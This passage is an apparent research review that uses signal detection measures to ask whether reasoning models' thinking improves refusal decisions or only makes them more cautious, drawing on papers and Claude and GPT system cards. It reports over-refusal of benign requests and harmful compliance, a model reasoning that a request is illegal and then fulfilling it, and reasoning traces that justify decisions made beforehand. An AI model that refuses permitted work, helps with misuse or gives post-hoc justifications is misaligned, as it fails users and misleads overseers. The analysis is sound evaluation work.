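| Both rates rise, and the interval for the change in d' lies inside a margin set beforehand | More ready to refuse; no important change in discrimination, provided the spreads are about equal |
| Both rates rise, and the interval for the change in d' is wide and includes zero | More ready to refuse; the effect on discrimination is unknown |
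| Both rates rise and d' changes, with no sweep | More ready to refuse; the change in d' may be an effect of unequal spreads, unless it would take an implausible slope |
| Thinking-on points lie on the thinking-off curve | Only more ready to refuse; a change of criterion could have given the same result without the extra thinking |
| The thinking-on curve is higher wherever the sweeps overlap | Better discrimination over that range of false-alarm rates |
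| The curves cross | Better discrimination at some false-alarm rates and worse at others |
| Neither rate changes, but many individual verdicts do | No overall effect on either quantity; thinking affects individual requests only if more verdicts change than between two thinking-off runs |

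## What happens to refusals when a model thinks more

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it had trained its o1 reasoning models to think about its safety policies before answering. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* compares o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on harmful requests from StrongREJECT and benign ones from XSTest. It reports that o1 got better at avoiding harmful answers while also answering more benign requests. Moving the refusal threshold alone wouldn't produce both gains, so o1 seems to discriminate better, but it is much less clear how much of that improvement comes from the thinking.

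### Teaching a model the policy

Ordinary safety training shows a model many requests with good and bad answers and leaves it to work out the rules. Deliberative alignment teaches it the rules directly, in four steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data.
2. It puts the relevant safety policy in the system prompt, gives the model a request, and records the reasoning and the answer. A grading model that can see the policy filters out poor examples.
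3. It removes the policy from the prompts and trains the model on the remaining examples, so the model learns to recall the policy in its own thinking.
4. It uses reinforcement learning, in which the grading model rewards good answers, to make that thinking more effective.

In OpenAI's published example, a user sends a disguised message asking how a pornography site can take payments that the police can't trace. In its reasoning trace, o1 works out what the message means, notes that running such a site may be legal but that hiding from the police suggests a crime, and recalls the policy on helping people break the law. It then refuses. In this single example, which OpenAI chose, the reasoning adds new evidence, because a quick look at the message would have revealed neither its meaning nor the relevant rule.

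OpenAI blames earlier models' mistakes on having to answer instantly and having to infer the rules from examples. Its method addresses both at once. In its announcement, OpenAI compares o1 only with other models, not with itself at different amounts of thinking. GPT-4o differs from o1 in how it was trained as well as in how long it thinks, and the Claude and Gemini models differ in almost everything. To isolate the effect of thinking, a tester would have to cut o1's thinking short, or train a model on the same policies and have it answer immediately.

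The two test sets are also poorly matched. The harmful requests were embedded in jailbreaks, while the benign ones were plain questions with alarming words in them. A model that had learned to recognise jailbreaks could do well on both sets without getting better at judging harm. So o1's result supports the method as a whole, but can't be attributed to thinking alone.

### Asking a chat model to reason first

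A change of prompt leaves the weights alone. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Before Refusal*, gave XSTest to five small chat models, once with a prompt to answer directly and once with a prompt to reason about the request first. All five refused fewer safe requests when they reasoned. Llama-2-7B-chat went from answering 84% of them to answering 94%. (The text of the paper gives the first figure as 86%, which in its table belongs to Llama-3-8B.)

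Si and colleagues conclude that reasoning reduces needless refusals without making the models less safe. They report both error rates, so we can calculate d' and c. For the table, we assumed the standard 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests and used the log-linear correction. Each cell gives the result for the direct prompt first and the reasoning prompt second.

| Model | Safe requests refused | Unsafe requests answered | d' | c |
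|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1, 2B | 52% to 46% | 0% to 1% | 2.76 to 2.34 | −1.43 to −1.07 |
| Gemma 1, 7B | 48% to 32% | 2% to 1% | 2.06 to 2.71 | −0.98 to −0.89 |
| Llama-2-7B | 16% to 6% | 0% to 1% | 3.80 to 3.78 | −0.91 to −0.35 |
| Llama-3-8B | 14% to 6% | 0% to 1% | 3.88 to 3.78 | −0.87 to −0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13% to 7% | 2% to 1% | 3.13 to 3.71 | −0.44 to −0.39 |

The paper's best-known result is for Llama-2-7B, but the calculation shows no gain in discrimination for that model, which became less ready to refuse. If its d' had stayed at 3.80 while its false alarms fell to 6%, it would have answered about two of the 200 unsafe requests, which matches the observed 1%. Gemma 7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the two models for which both kinds of error fell, appear to discriminate better.

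But all these d' values depend on a handful of answers to unsafe requests. The published rates are rounded, and if Llama-2-7B's 1% stands for one answer instead of two, its d' rises to 3.97. The 95% interval for the change in its d' is roughly ±1. Llama-2-7B certainly refused fewer safe requests, but we can't tell from the data whether it also became more likely to give harmful answers, because it hardly ever gave any.

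Suppose the model's true d' with the direct prompt was 4.5, which is compatible with zero harmful answers in 200. Lowering false alarms from 16% to 6% only by raising the refusal threshold would then have added about 0.3 harmful answers on average. A test on which a model refuses every harmful request is nearly as uninformative as a test without benign requests, because it doesn't reveal the additional harmful answers that a higher threshold would cause. Si and colleagues needed harder unsafe requests that the models sometimes answered.

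The wording of the prompt changed along with the amount of thinking. A third condition, with the reasoning prompt but no thinking, would help separate the two effects.

### Training a model to explain before it refuses

In their main experiment, Si and colleagues fine-tuned 15 base models on 1,800 ordinary requests and 200 harmful ones. In the control version, a refusal immediately followed each harmful request. In the other versions, an explanation written by the model or by GPT-4 came before the refusal. This comparison is better controlled than OpenAI's because the requests and starting models were the same across versions.

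Llama-2-70B trained with GPT-4's explanations answered 96% of the safe XSTest requests, up from 64% in the control version. This is a little surprising, since every explanation in the training data ended in a refusal, and the model could have learned to refuse whenever it thought about safety. Si and colleagues argue instead that it learned to rely less on alarming words.

Here too the model answered almost no unsafe requests in either version, so it may have discriminated better or only raised its threshold for refusing. Si and colleagues report how often four models complied with harmful requests from two sets. Models trained on their own explanations complied more often than the control versions in six of the eight comparisons, by one to three percentage points. Models trained on GPT-4's explanations complied more often in three, less often in two and equally often in three. Training on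 its own explanations may therefore make a model somewhat less ready to refuse, and better explanations may mostly prevent this, but the differences are too small to settle the question.

### More thinking under attack

Harmful compliance is much more common when someone is trying to cause it. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, against several kinds of attack. They varied only the setting that OpenAI uses to make the models think longer on ordinary tasks. They did not train the models against these attacks or, outside the image tests, use any special prompt. This isolates the effect of more thinking much better than comparing o1 with GPT-4o does.

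The results depended on how clear the rule was. On many tasks with an unambiguous right answer, such as solving an arithmetic problem while ignoring text meant to divert the model, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as thinking increased. In a few cases it rose first, apparently because a model needs some thinking to follow the attacker's instructions at all. On requests for help with misuse, more thinking did not always reduce the attacker's success. The attacker often found a wording that the model could answer without clearly breaking the policy.

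Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge and the policy to the law. More time can help a judge apply a clear law but can't fill gaps in it. Even their human raters often disagreed about whether an answer to a misuse request was harmful, for example when it gave general information about a crime without much practical detail. Disputed labels like these limit measured discrimination, and longer thinking can't raise that limit.

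Attack success, their main measure, counts only the attacks that succeed, not the harmless requests a model wrongly refuses. Excessive caution probably doesn't explain the fall in attack success on arithmetic, since the same setting makes these models better at ordinary mathematics. For misuse requests, the defence is to refuse, so without refusal rates on similar benign requests, a fall in attack success could come from either better discrimination or more caution.

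In some settings, longer thinking didn't make attacks on the ambiguous requests less successful. This is some evidence that it didn't make the models much more likely to refuse requests of every kind, since that should have reduced the success of these attacks too. The evidence isn't decisive, because the attacker could respond to a stricter model by trying another wording.

### The same Claude models with thinking on and off

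Developers now publish a system card with each major model, describing its abilities and safety tests. The most useful one for this question is Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, which gives both error rates for four models with thinking on and off. The harmful requests were clear violations of Anthropic's usage policy, and the benign ones were legitimate questions on sensitive topics. Anthropic ran both sets in six languages.

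| Model | Harmful responses to harmful requests, off to on | Benign requests refused, off to on | d', off to on | c, off to on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.14% to 0.58% | 0.17% to 0.08% | 5.21 to 5.68 | +0.33 to +0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.68% to 0.58% | 0.05% to 0.04% | 5.42 to 5.88 | +0.58 to +0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.78% to 0.60% | 0.12% to 0.08% | 5.45 to 5.67 | +0.31 to +0.32 |
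| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.30% to 0.15% | 0.18% to 0.27% | 5.66 to 5.75 | +0.08 to −0.09 |

Harmful responses and needless refusals both became rarer in the first three models. d' rose by 0.47 ± 0.17 for Opus 4.1, 0.46 ± 0.23 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.21 ± 0.16 for Haiku 4.5, where the ranges combine Anthropic's published margins of error as if they were independent. For Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, the fall in needless refusals is within the margins of error, so the evidence for these two models is only that harmful responses became rarer without a visible rise in needless refusals.

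In Opus 4.5, by contrast, thinking halved harmful responses but raised needless refusals by half. The refusal threshold, c, changed by −0.17 ± 0.07, and discrimination, d', changed by 0.09 ± 0.13. For a threshold shift alone to explain both the drop in harmful responses and the rise in needless refusals, the evidence would have to vary about 1.7 times as much for benign requests as for harmful ones, though equal variation is also possible within the margins of error. The data therefore support the view that thinking made Opus 4.5 more ready to refuse, but they don't show whether it affected discrimination.

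Anthropic also noticed the reversal and found the extra refusals mainly on questions about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking, where thinking sometimes made the model more cautious about legitimate questions. This looks more like the stricter rule on one topic in the lock-picking example than a general change in caution. Separate refusal rates for each topic would show which it is.

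With requests like those in the test, thinking would prevent about 150 harmful responses from Opus 4.5 per 100,000 harmful requests and add about 90 needless refusals per 100,000 benign ones. If only one request in 1,000 were harmful, thinking would add about 600 needless refusals for each harmful response it prevented.

The gains in the other three models warrant caution for two reasons. First, Anthropic describes both tests as nearly saturated. A d' above 5 means that the requests were easy, and it comes from the far tails of the bell curves, where the assumption of normality matters most. Second, the six languages share the same translated requests, so the margins of error may understate how much the results would change with a new set of requests.

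The bigger worry is how Anthropic scores the responses. It counts any harmless response to a harmful request as a success, including a safe partial answer, but on benign requests it counts only refusals as errors. A cautious half-answer therefore passes on both kinds of request. If thinking led Sonnet 4.5 to give more half-answers to everything, its d' would rise on this test.

### What the newer Claude cards leave out

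Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 no longer reports results with thinking on and off separately. Anthropic now averages the two for Sonnet and Opus models, and reports only results with thinking on for the Mythos and Fable models, which always think. Averaging makes the tables easier to keep consistent, but it hides the kind of change that appeared in Opus 4.5. It also makes comparisons between the two groups less fair, since half of Sonnet 5's results come from runs without thinking.

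The card does vary the system prompt, which can also move a criterion. Anthropic ran four of the models both without a system prompt and with the one it uses on claude.ai, which contains safety instructions. For Sonnet 5, the prompt cut harmful responses from 3.35% to 0.80% and raised needless refusals from 0.59% to 1.54%. Its c fell from +0.34 to −0.12, while its d' rose from 4.35 to 4.57. Across all four models, c fell by between 0.22 and 0.72, and d' rose in two and fell in two. Thinking moved c by only 0.17 in Opus 4.5. This comparison is rough because the models and requests differ, but it supports the suspicion that a developer who only wants more caution can get it more easily from a prompt than from thinking.

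Sonnet 5 also shows that overall c can stay almost the same when a model becomes less strict on one topic and stricter on another, because the two shifts can cancel out. Without the system prompt, Sonnet 5 made more errors of both kinds than the older Sonnet 4.6, so d' fell from 4.65 to 4.35, while c hardly moved. Anthropic traces most of the extra harmful responses to illegal drugs, where advice on reducing harm sometimes included specific doses, and most of the extra refusals to explosives, where the model sometimes responded cautiously to questions about safety procedures and regulation.

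A separate test of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses 61 malicious requests, such as creating malware, and 61 dual-use or benign ones, such as checking a website for vulnerabilities. Anthropic ran each request ten times. In the table, every failure to help with a permitted request counts as a refusal.

| Model | Malicious requests refused | Permitted requests not helped | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
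| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.60% | 2.67% | 2.66 | +0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.37% | 8.45% | 2.81 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.24% | 5.16% | 3.30 | −0.02 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 96.21% | 10.84% | 3.01 | −0.27 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.25% | 0.36% | 3.98 | +0.70 |

Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but over-refuses more. In signal detection terms, nearly all of the change is in the criterion, c, which fell by 0.63, while sensitivity, d', rose by 0.15. If ten runs of the same request always gave the same verdict, the test would have only 61 independent observations each for malicious and benign requests. The intervals would then be about ±0.5 for the change in c and ±1.0 for the change in d', so only the change in c would be distinguishable from zero. However, the comparison is between two models, so it can't show what effect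 thinking had.

Mythos 5 refused fewer malicious requests than Mythos Preview, so it would look less safe if judged on those requests alone. But it also failed to help in only about two of its 610 permitted runs, compared with 66 for Mythos Preview. Its d' is about one unit higher, although this estimate is imprecise because it depends on about two runs.

The same card includes a test of computer-use agents on malicious tasks, with no benign tasks for comparison. Sonnet 5 refused 84.7% of tasks and Sonnet 4.6 refused 84.8%, averaged over runs with thinking on and off.

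By contrast, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, a later model, rarely refused benign requests on sensitive topics but responded badly to harmful ones somewhat more often than recent Claude models. A higher threshold for refusing would produce that pattern, but so would several other changes.

### OpenAI's models, and blocks by a separate classifier

Recent GPT models don't allow an equally clean comparison. When GPT-5 came out, OpenAI evaluated gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main as separate models, so comparing them has the same problem as comparing o1 with GPT-4o.

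OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) again claims a Pareto improvement, now over GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI found that Astra handled harmful requests more safely, refused fewer harmless ones, and added fewer excessive or judgmental caveats. Counting caveats is a useful addition because it can reveal when a model hedges instead of refusing. However, the claim compares different models rather than different effort levels.

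Part of the gain on harmful requests could also come from how OpenAI chose its tests. It built its main benchmarks from difficult real conversations in which its existing models did not yet respond well, so a new model that was only equally good overall would still tend to score higher than they did. OpenAI discloses this selection and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. The improvement may still be real, but its size is hard to judge.

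According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained Astra so that its refusal boundary can become stricter for users OpenAI has flagged as possibly high-risk, and can cover more requests that have both harmless and harmful uses. This is in effect an adjustable criterion. If researchers could set it themselves, they could trace a ROC curve at each effort level without rewriting the prompt, as long as the setting didn't also change what the model treats as harmful.

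Providers also block some requests with separate filters, as in Jordan's test. Anthropic runs classifiers on all Sonnet 5 traffic to detect cybersecurity misuse. By default, they block prohibited uses and high-risk dual-use work, such as developing exploits, but security professionals who do such work for good reasons can apply for an exemption. Sonnet 5 made some progress on three tests of hacking ability with the blocks off, but scored zero on all three with them on. Anthropic tests the model's own refusals without these blocks, and OpenAI does the same for Astra's main safety tests.

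SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several versions of one OpenAI model with different safeguards. One benchmark tested whether the model would help evade the screening of DNA orders, which is meant to stop people from obtaining dangerous sequences. Every version with the full production safeguards always refused. But an early version with the biological classifiers switched off rarely refused, unlike earlier OpenAI models that SecureBio had tested in the same way.

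A tester with access only to the production version would have seen every request refused at any effort level, and could have credited the refusals to the model's thinking. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request in the benchmark even without the classifiers. Because all of those requests were harmful, the results don't show whether the new version recognizes this kind of misuse better or has become reluctant to discuss DNA synthesis.

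### What each comparison can support

Of these sources, only the prompt experiment by Si and colleagues and the Opus 4.5 card vary how much the same model thinks and report errors on both harmful and benign requests.

| Study | How deliberation varied | Both error rates? | Verdict the data permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, deliberative alignment | o1 against models with other training and little or no thinking | Yes, on poorly matched requests | Better discrimination by o1; the share due to thinking is unknown |
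| Si and colleagues, prompts | Direct prompt against reasoning prompt, same weights | Yes | Fewer needless refusals; discrimination undetermined, because the models refused almost every unsafe request |
| Si and colleagues, fine-tuning | Training with or without an explanation before each refusal | Yes | Fewer needless refusals; discrimination undetermined for the same reason |
| Zaremba and colleagues | More or less thinking, same weights | Main measure is attack success only | Fewer successful attacks where the rule is clear; no verdict on discrimination or caution for misuse requests |
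| Anthropic, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 | Thinking on or off in the same model | Yes | Better discrimination, unless thinking mainly produced more partial answers |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.5 | Thinking on or off in the same model | Yes | More ready to refuse; effect on discrimination unknown |
| Anthropic, Sonnet 5 coding test | Not varied; a new model against an older one | Yes | More ready to refuse than Sonnet 4.6; nothing about thinking |
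| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Not varied; a new model against older ones | Yes | Better handling of both kinds of request; nothing about thinking |

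## Whether the decision is made before the thinking

If a model has settled whether to refuse before it starts thinking, the thinking can't improve its discrimination. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) looked for signs of such early decisions in four open reasoning models (Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B). They conclude that thinking mostly follows through on a decision the model reaches very early. Their evidence for an early decision is fairly good, but they have weaker evidence that thinking leaves discrimination unchanged.

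They deliberately chose hard requests. The 2,500 harmful ones are 2,000 jailbreaks from the WildJailbreak set and 500 expert-written requests about national security and public safety. The 2,885 benign ones come from OR-Bench-Hard, FalseReject and CoCoNot, a set about when models should decline. Four safety classifiers judged each final answer. An answer counted as a refusal if at least three classifiers labeled it one, and a tie counted as compliance.

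### Predicting the outcome from the first token

A language model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, which also carries information about the text before it. Ri and colleagues recorded the hidden state of the first token of the model's thinking. They trained a probe, a logistic regression, to predict from this hidden state whether the model would eventually refuse. They tested the probe only on requests it hadn't seen in training.

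The area under the probe's ROC curve (AUROC) was between 0.84 and 0.95. Its yes-or-no predictions were right for 76% to 88% of requests, averaged over refusals and answers.

As a control, Ri and colleagues trained a second probe on the text of the first token alone. Its AUROC was about 0.5 (chance) for three models and 0.60 for GPT-OSS-20B, so the information is in the hidden state and not in the word. But this control is easy to pass if the first word hardly varies, because such a word can't predict much. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) sampled many responses to harmful requests from two small reasoning models and found that the vast majority began with words like "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model went on to refuse. A more informative control would be a classifier trained on the text of the request. If the classifier did as well as the probe, the probe might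 only have learned what kind of request the model had received.

Even a perfect probe wouldn't show that the thinking had no effect on the decision. Anyone who sees the question "What is 17 × 24?" can predict that a competent person will say 408, but that person still has to do the multiplication. Similarly, a probe can predict that a model will refuse a plain request for bomb-making instructions as long as the hidden state encodes what the request is about, whether or not the model needs its thinking to reach the refusal. Ri and colleagues acknowledge that some requests are clear enough to decide trivially.

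Experiments on ordinary questions support this caution. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used probes to predict the yes-or-no answers of five small chat models before the models began to reason. When the task was spotting anachronisms or judging social behaviour, where reasoning added little accuracy for most of the models, the probes' area under the curve was at least 0.988. It was 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. The models' answers to general-knowledge questions were often predictable from the start of the trace. On graduate-level science questions, prediction accuracy started much lower and improved as the trace went on.

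Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, showed that before a reasoning model had written any thinking, a probe could predict whether it would call an external tool. To test what causes the decision, they then steered the model along the direction that separates calling the tool from not calling it. At the strongest setting, this reversed 11% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and whether they steered toward or away from a tool call. Steering along an unrelated direction reversed none. After a reversal, the trace often contained a justification of the new decision as fluent as the one for the old decision.

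That is good evidence that the direction affects the decision. But Esakkiraja and colleagues kept steering while the model was thinking, so the steering may have changed the decision through the thinking rather than before it. The steering experiments by Cox and colleagues have the same limitation. In the one reasoning model they tried, they could partly predict the answers in advance but could rarely change them.

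### Cutting the thinking short

Ri and colleagues also intervened on the trace itself. For each request, they sampled eight traces, cut each one at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length, and sampled eight final answers from every cut. They measured how much the eight answers varied in whether they refused, on a scale where eight coin flips would average 0.875.

Even when the thinking was cut off after the first 20%, disagreement was below 0.2 in all four models, and it fell further with later cuts. A score of 0.2 would result if every cut trace led to the same verdict about 94% of the time. Ri and colleagues conclude that the outcome rarely changes after the first fifth of the thinking.

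The measure doesn't quite establish that, because it only compares answers from the same cut. Suppose all eight answers comply after 20% of a trace and all eight refuse after 100%. Disagreement is zero both times, although the thinking has reversed the outcome. A direct test would count how often the majority verdict at 20% matches the verdict at the end. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, a 2026 study of when reasoning models settle on an answer, also notes that a forced early answer only shows what the model would commit to if it had to stop there.

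A fifth of the way through a trace, the model has also done some thinking. In a 500-token trace, it has written 100 tokens, enough to identify the request and recall the relevant rule. If the useful reasoning happens in those tokens, thinking could improve discrimination early on and have no further effect.

### Thinking on and off

In the most direct comparison, Ri and colleagues gave each model the same requests with and without thinking, sampled 32 answers to each request in each condition, and took the majority verdict. The verdict was the same in both conditions for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and the kind of request. No model improved on both harmful and benign requests. Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more with thinking on, and GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more.

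Two looser measures, which counted small shifts in the refusal rate as well as reversed majorities, gave similar results, though Phi-4-Reasoning differed slightly. Making the models think past the point where they would normally stop also had little effect.

They interpret all this as movement along a trade-off between the two kinds of error. But requiring both error rates to fall is a stricter test than requiring d' to rise. A model that gets better at discriminating may still answer more harmful requests than before if it also raises its threshold for refusing. Qwen3-8B with thinking on refused 13.1% of the harmful requests and 6.0% of the benign ones. Suppose that with thinking off it had refused 20% of the harmful ones. The table shows three possible refusal rates for the benign ones in that case.

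| Benign requests refused, thinking off (hypothetical) | d', off to on | Effect of thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.63 to 0.43 | Less ready to refuse, worse at discriminating |
| 10% | 0.44 to 0.43 | Only less ready to refuse |
| 15% | 0.20 to 0.43 | Less ready to refuse, better at discriminating |

In all three cases, thinking helps on benign requests and hurts on harmful ones, so the model fails the test of improving on both. Only the middle case is purely a change in caution.

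Ri and colleagues give exact refusal rates with thinking on but show the rates with thinking off only in charts, so the change in d' can't be calculated exactly. The values with thinking on are below. The rates average the verdicts of the four classifiers.

| Model, thinking on | Harmful requests refused | Benign requests refused | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.1% | 6.0% | 0.43 | +1.34 |
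| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 29.4% | 21.2% | 0.26 | +0.67 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 52.7% | 38.5% | 0.36 | +0.11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 73.5% | 44.9% | 0.76 | −0.25 |

The models differ enormously in how readily they refuse, and all of them discriminate badly on these requests, in large part because the requests are hard. With plain harmful requests from AdvBench and the safe ones from XSTest, Qwen3-8B has a d' of 3.47. Thinking therefore had plenty of room to improve discrimination on the hard set, which is large enough to measure a change in d' to within about 0.14 in any of the four models. Publishing the eight missing rates would do much to settle whether thinking changed d' here.

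Some of the difference between thinking on and thinking off, which cuts the trace at 0%, may also come from an unfamiliar format. Qwen3 models are trained to answer after an empty thought, but a model that has always thought before answering may behave strangely without it. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of how models decide whether to intervene or hold back, found that removing the reasoning entirely made its base model intervene almost every time. Part of the effect of cutting a trace came from disrupting the format, but a comparison with neutral filler showed that the content of the reasoning still had a measurable but modest influence. A similar filler condition would help here.

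### Changes of stance within a trace

Reasoning traces often look like deliberation. The model notes a danger, then thinks of an innocent explanation, then worries again. To find out whether these swings affect the answer, Ri and colleagues took 250 harmful and 250 benign requests and sampled four traces for each. Three commercial models labelled every sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. (All three gave the same label to 64% of the sentences in a check, so the labels are usable but noisy.)

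Only 15% to 34% of traces contained a swing from one side to the other. For each swing, Ri and colleagues cut the trace just before and just after it, sampled 100 final answers from each cut, and compared the refusal rates. Between 71% and 92% of swings made no statistically significant difference to the refusal rate. About three-quarters happened when at least 95% of the answers already fell on one side.

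This test is better than the one based on disagreement because it compares two points in the same trace. But it can miss small effects. With 100 answers at each point, a shift has to reach about 14 percentage points to be significant when the answers are evenly split.

The significant swings are also less rare than they seem from the percentages. There were 9 per 100 traces in GPT-OSS-20B, 10 in Qwen3-8B, 14 in Phi-4-Reasoning and 19 in Olmo-3-7B-Think, and nearly all moved the outcome in the direction the text leaned. They could have improved discrimination noticeably if most of them corrected mistakes. We can't tell their effect on d' from these counts, though, because the text can lean toward the wrong answer.

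Other research confirms that the text of a trace does not reliably predict the answer. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, tried to predict whether models of 7 to 32 billion parameters would give a harmful answer to a harmful request. A probe on the hidden states did better than people or GPT-4.1 reading the trace, and it also worked before the thinking had finished. In their opening example, the model concludes in its trace that the request is illegal, then fulfils it.

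Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, also describe safety reasoning as often a "rubber stamp". They gave four small open models 1,000 harmful requests. The thinking usually stayed harmless, and when it turned harmful, the answer was seldom harmless. This pattern would be expected whether the thinking merely justified a decision already made or determined the decision, so it doesn't show which happened.

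### The same request with different traces

Holding the request constant and varying the trace is a cleaner test of causation. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi did this in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025, revised 2026) with 2,446 harmful and borderline requests. They sampled five traces for each request and five answers from each trace, and a judge scored each answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full help). If the request alone determined the outcome, answers from one trace should vary as much as answers from different traces. The table gives the average standard deviation of the scores.

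| Model | All answers to a request | Answers from a single trace |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the trace reduced the variation in every model, and Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that the trace has a causal influence on refusal. But some of the reduction would be expected anyway, because five answers tend to vary less than 25 from the same source. If scores were only 0 or 1 and the trace made no difference, the average variation would still fall by about 12% when the outcomes were evenly split, and by more than half when one of them was very rare. The falls of 38% to 49% in the first three models are therefore weak evidence by themselves, but the 93% fall in GPT-OSS-20B is too large to explain this way.

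Individual requests provide better evidence, such as one for a lesson in identity theft. The distilled Llama model answered it ten times from each of five traces. Two traces led to full help every time, and the other three led to refusal every time. Chance would almost never produce that split, so the trace determined whether the model helped or refused on this request.

Yamaguchi and colleagues then looked for the point in a trace where the model decides. They chose requests where different traces led to opposite outcomes, cut a trace off after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on, and had the model continue thinking from each cut ten times. In the distilled Llama model, the first sentence often determined the outcome. If the model opened by noting that "someone is asking me" how to commit identity theft, it refused all 15 times. If it opened with "I'm trying to figure out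 how someone might" do it, it almost always helped. The same openings had similar effects on the distilled Qwen model, which learned from the same teacher.

The outcome emerged more gradually in GPT-OSS-20B. OpenAI trained that model to reason about safety policies, whereas the distilled models learned by imitating another model's traces. That may explain the difference, but the models also differ in size.

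The two groups of researchers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Yamaguchi and colleagues located the decision only on requests where the trace mattered, and the small spreads for Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B imply that on most requests it didn't matter which trace the model wrote. The probe's errors in the other study leave room for a minority of requests that the model hasn't settled in advance. Both sets of results are compatible with a decision that usually forms early, sometimes from the request itself and sometimes from the first few sentences of thinking. (Yamaguchi and colleagues also point out that a consistent outcome doesn't prove an early decision, since a model could reason its way to the same conclusion every time.)

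When the randomly chosen opening of a trace decides the outcome, it adds noise. The request is equally harmful however the trace begins, so this noise can only make the model worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. A majority vote over several traces could average the noise out, but a longer trace probably couldn't.

The opening words of a model's thinking can also shift its threshold for refusing. Yang and colleagues made two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models begin their thinking with a short phrase about considering safety first. They measured harmful answers on StrongREJECT and refusals of safe requests on XSTest.

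| Model | Harmful requests answered harmfully | Safe requests refused | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Llama, 8B | 37.3% to 10.5% | 5.2% to 22.4% | 1.95 to 2.01 | +0.65 to −0.25 |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 49.2% to 24.6% | 13.2% to 38.0% | 1.14 to 0.99 | +0.55 to −0.19 |

The changes in d' were well within chance variation, while c fell by 0.90 and 0.74. In these models, a few words at the start of the thinking made refusal much more likely without detectably improving discrimination. Most of the safety defences that Ri and colleagues tested also reduced one kind of error while increasing the other.

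### Larger models

The main experiments on refusal cover open models of about 7 to 20 billion parameters. Ri and colleagues repeated one measurement on Qwen3-32B and again found that hidden states for eventual refusals and eventual answers were far apart at the start of the thinking, closer in the middle and far apart again at the end. They didn't report the on/off or sentence-level tests for that model.

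Larger models may decide early more often. Boppana and colleagues compared versions of DeepSeek-R1 from 1.5 to 671 billion parameters on general-knowledge questions, and their probes generally predicted the answer more accurately at the start of the trace in larger models. A larger model probably knows more of the answers without working them out. It is unclear whether the same holds for refusals, because recognising a disguised harmful request may take more reasoning than recalling a fact.

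In Anthropic's tests of Claude, by contrast, both kinds of error fell in three of four models with thinking on, although the requests were much easier and the scoring could have hidden a rise in partial answers. Testing when those models decide would require access to their hidden states or control over their raw traces, which outside researchers generally don't have.

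## What safety training for reasoning models does to over-refusal

If thinking does little to improve a model's decisions about harm, developers can try to make it help more. Researchers have mostly tried this by inserting safety reminders into the thinking while the model runs, or by training the model on reasoning traces that discuss safety. Ri and colleagues re-ran nine such methods on the four open models from their study of early decisions, using the same hard requests. None of the 36 combinations of method and model reduced both harmful compliance and over-refusal, and 32 of them increased over-refusal.

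They call this a trade-off, but d' may still have changed. The choice of requests alone can't explain a change in d' of more than about 0.14 on this test.

### Reminders at run time

SafePath is the simplest of the three run-time methods. In the version that needs no training, it starts the model's thinking with the words "Let's think about safety first" and doesn't intervene again. PSR, or progressive self-reflection, prompts the model every 32 tokens to check whether its text is harmful. If so, PSR discards those 32 tokens and has the model rewrite them. SafeRemind adds a sentence asking whether the request involves potentially harmful content when the model's uncertainty about its next word drops suddenly, which may mark the point where it settles on a decision. It does this up to three times.

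Each cell gives d' and then c.

| | Qwen3-8B | Olmo-3-7B-Think | Phi-4-Reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 0.43, +1.34 | 0.26, +0.67 | 0.36, +0.11 | 0.76, −0.25 |
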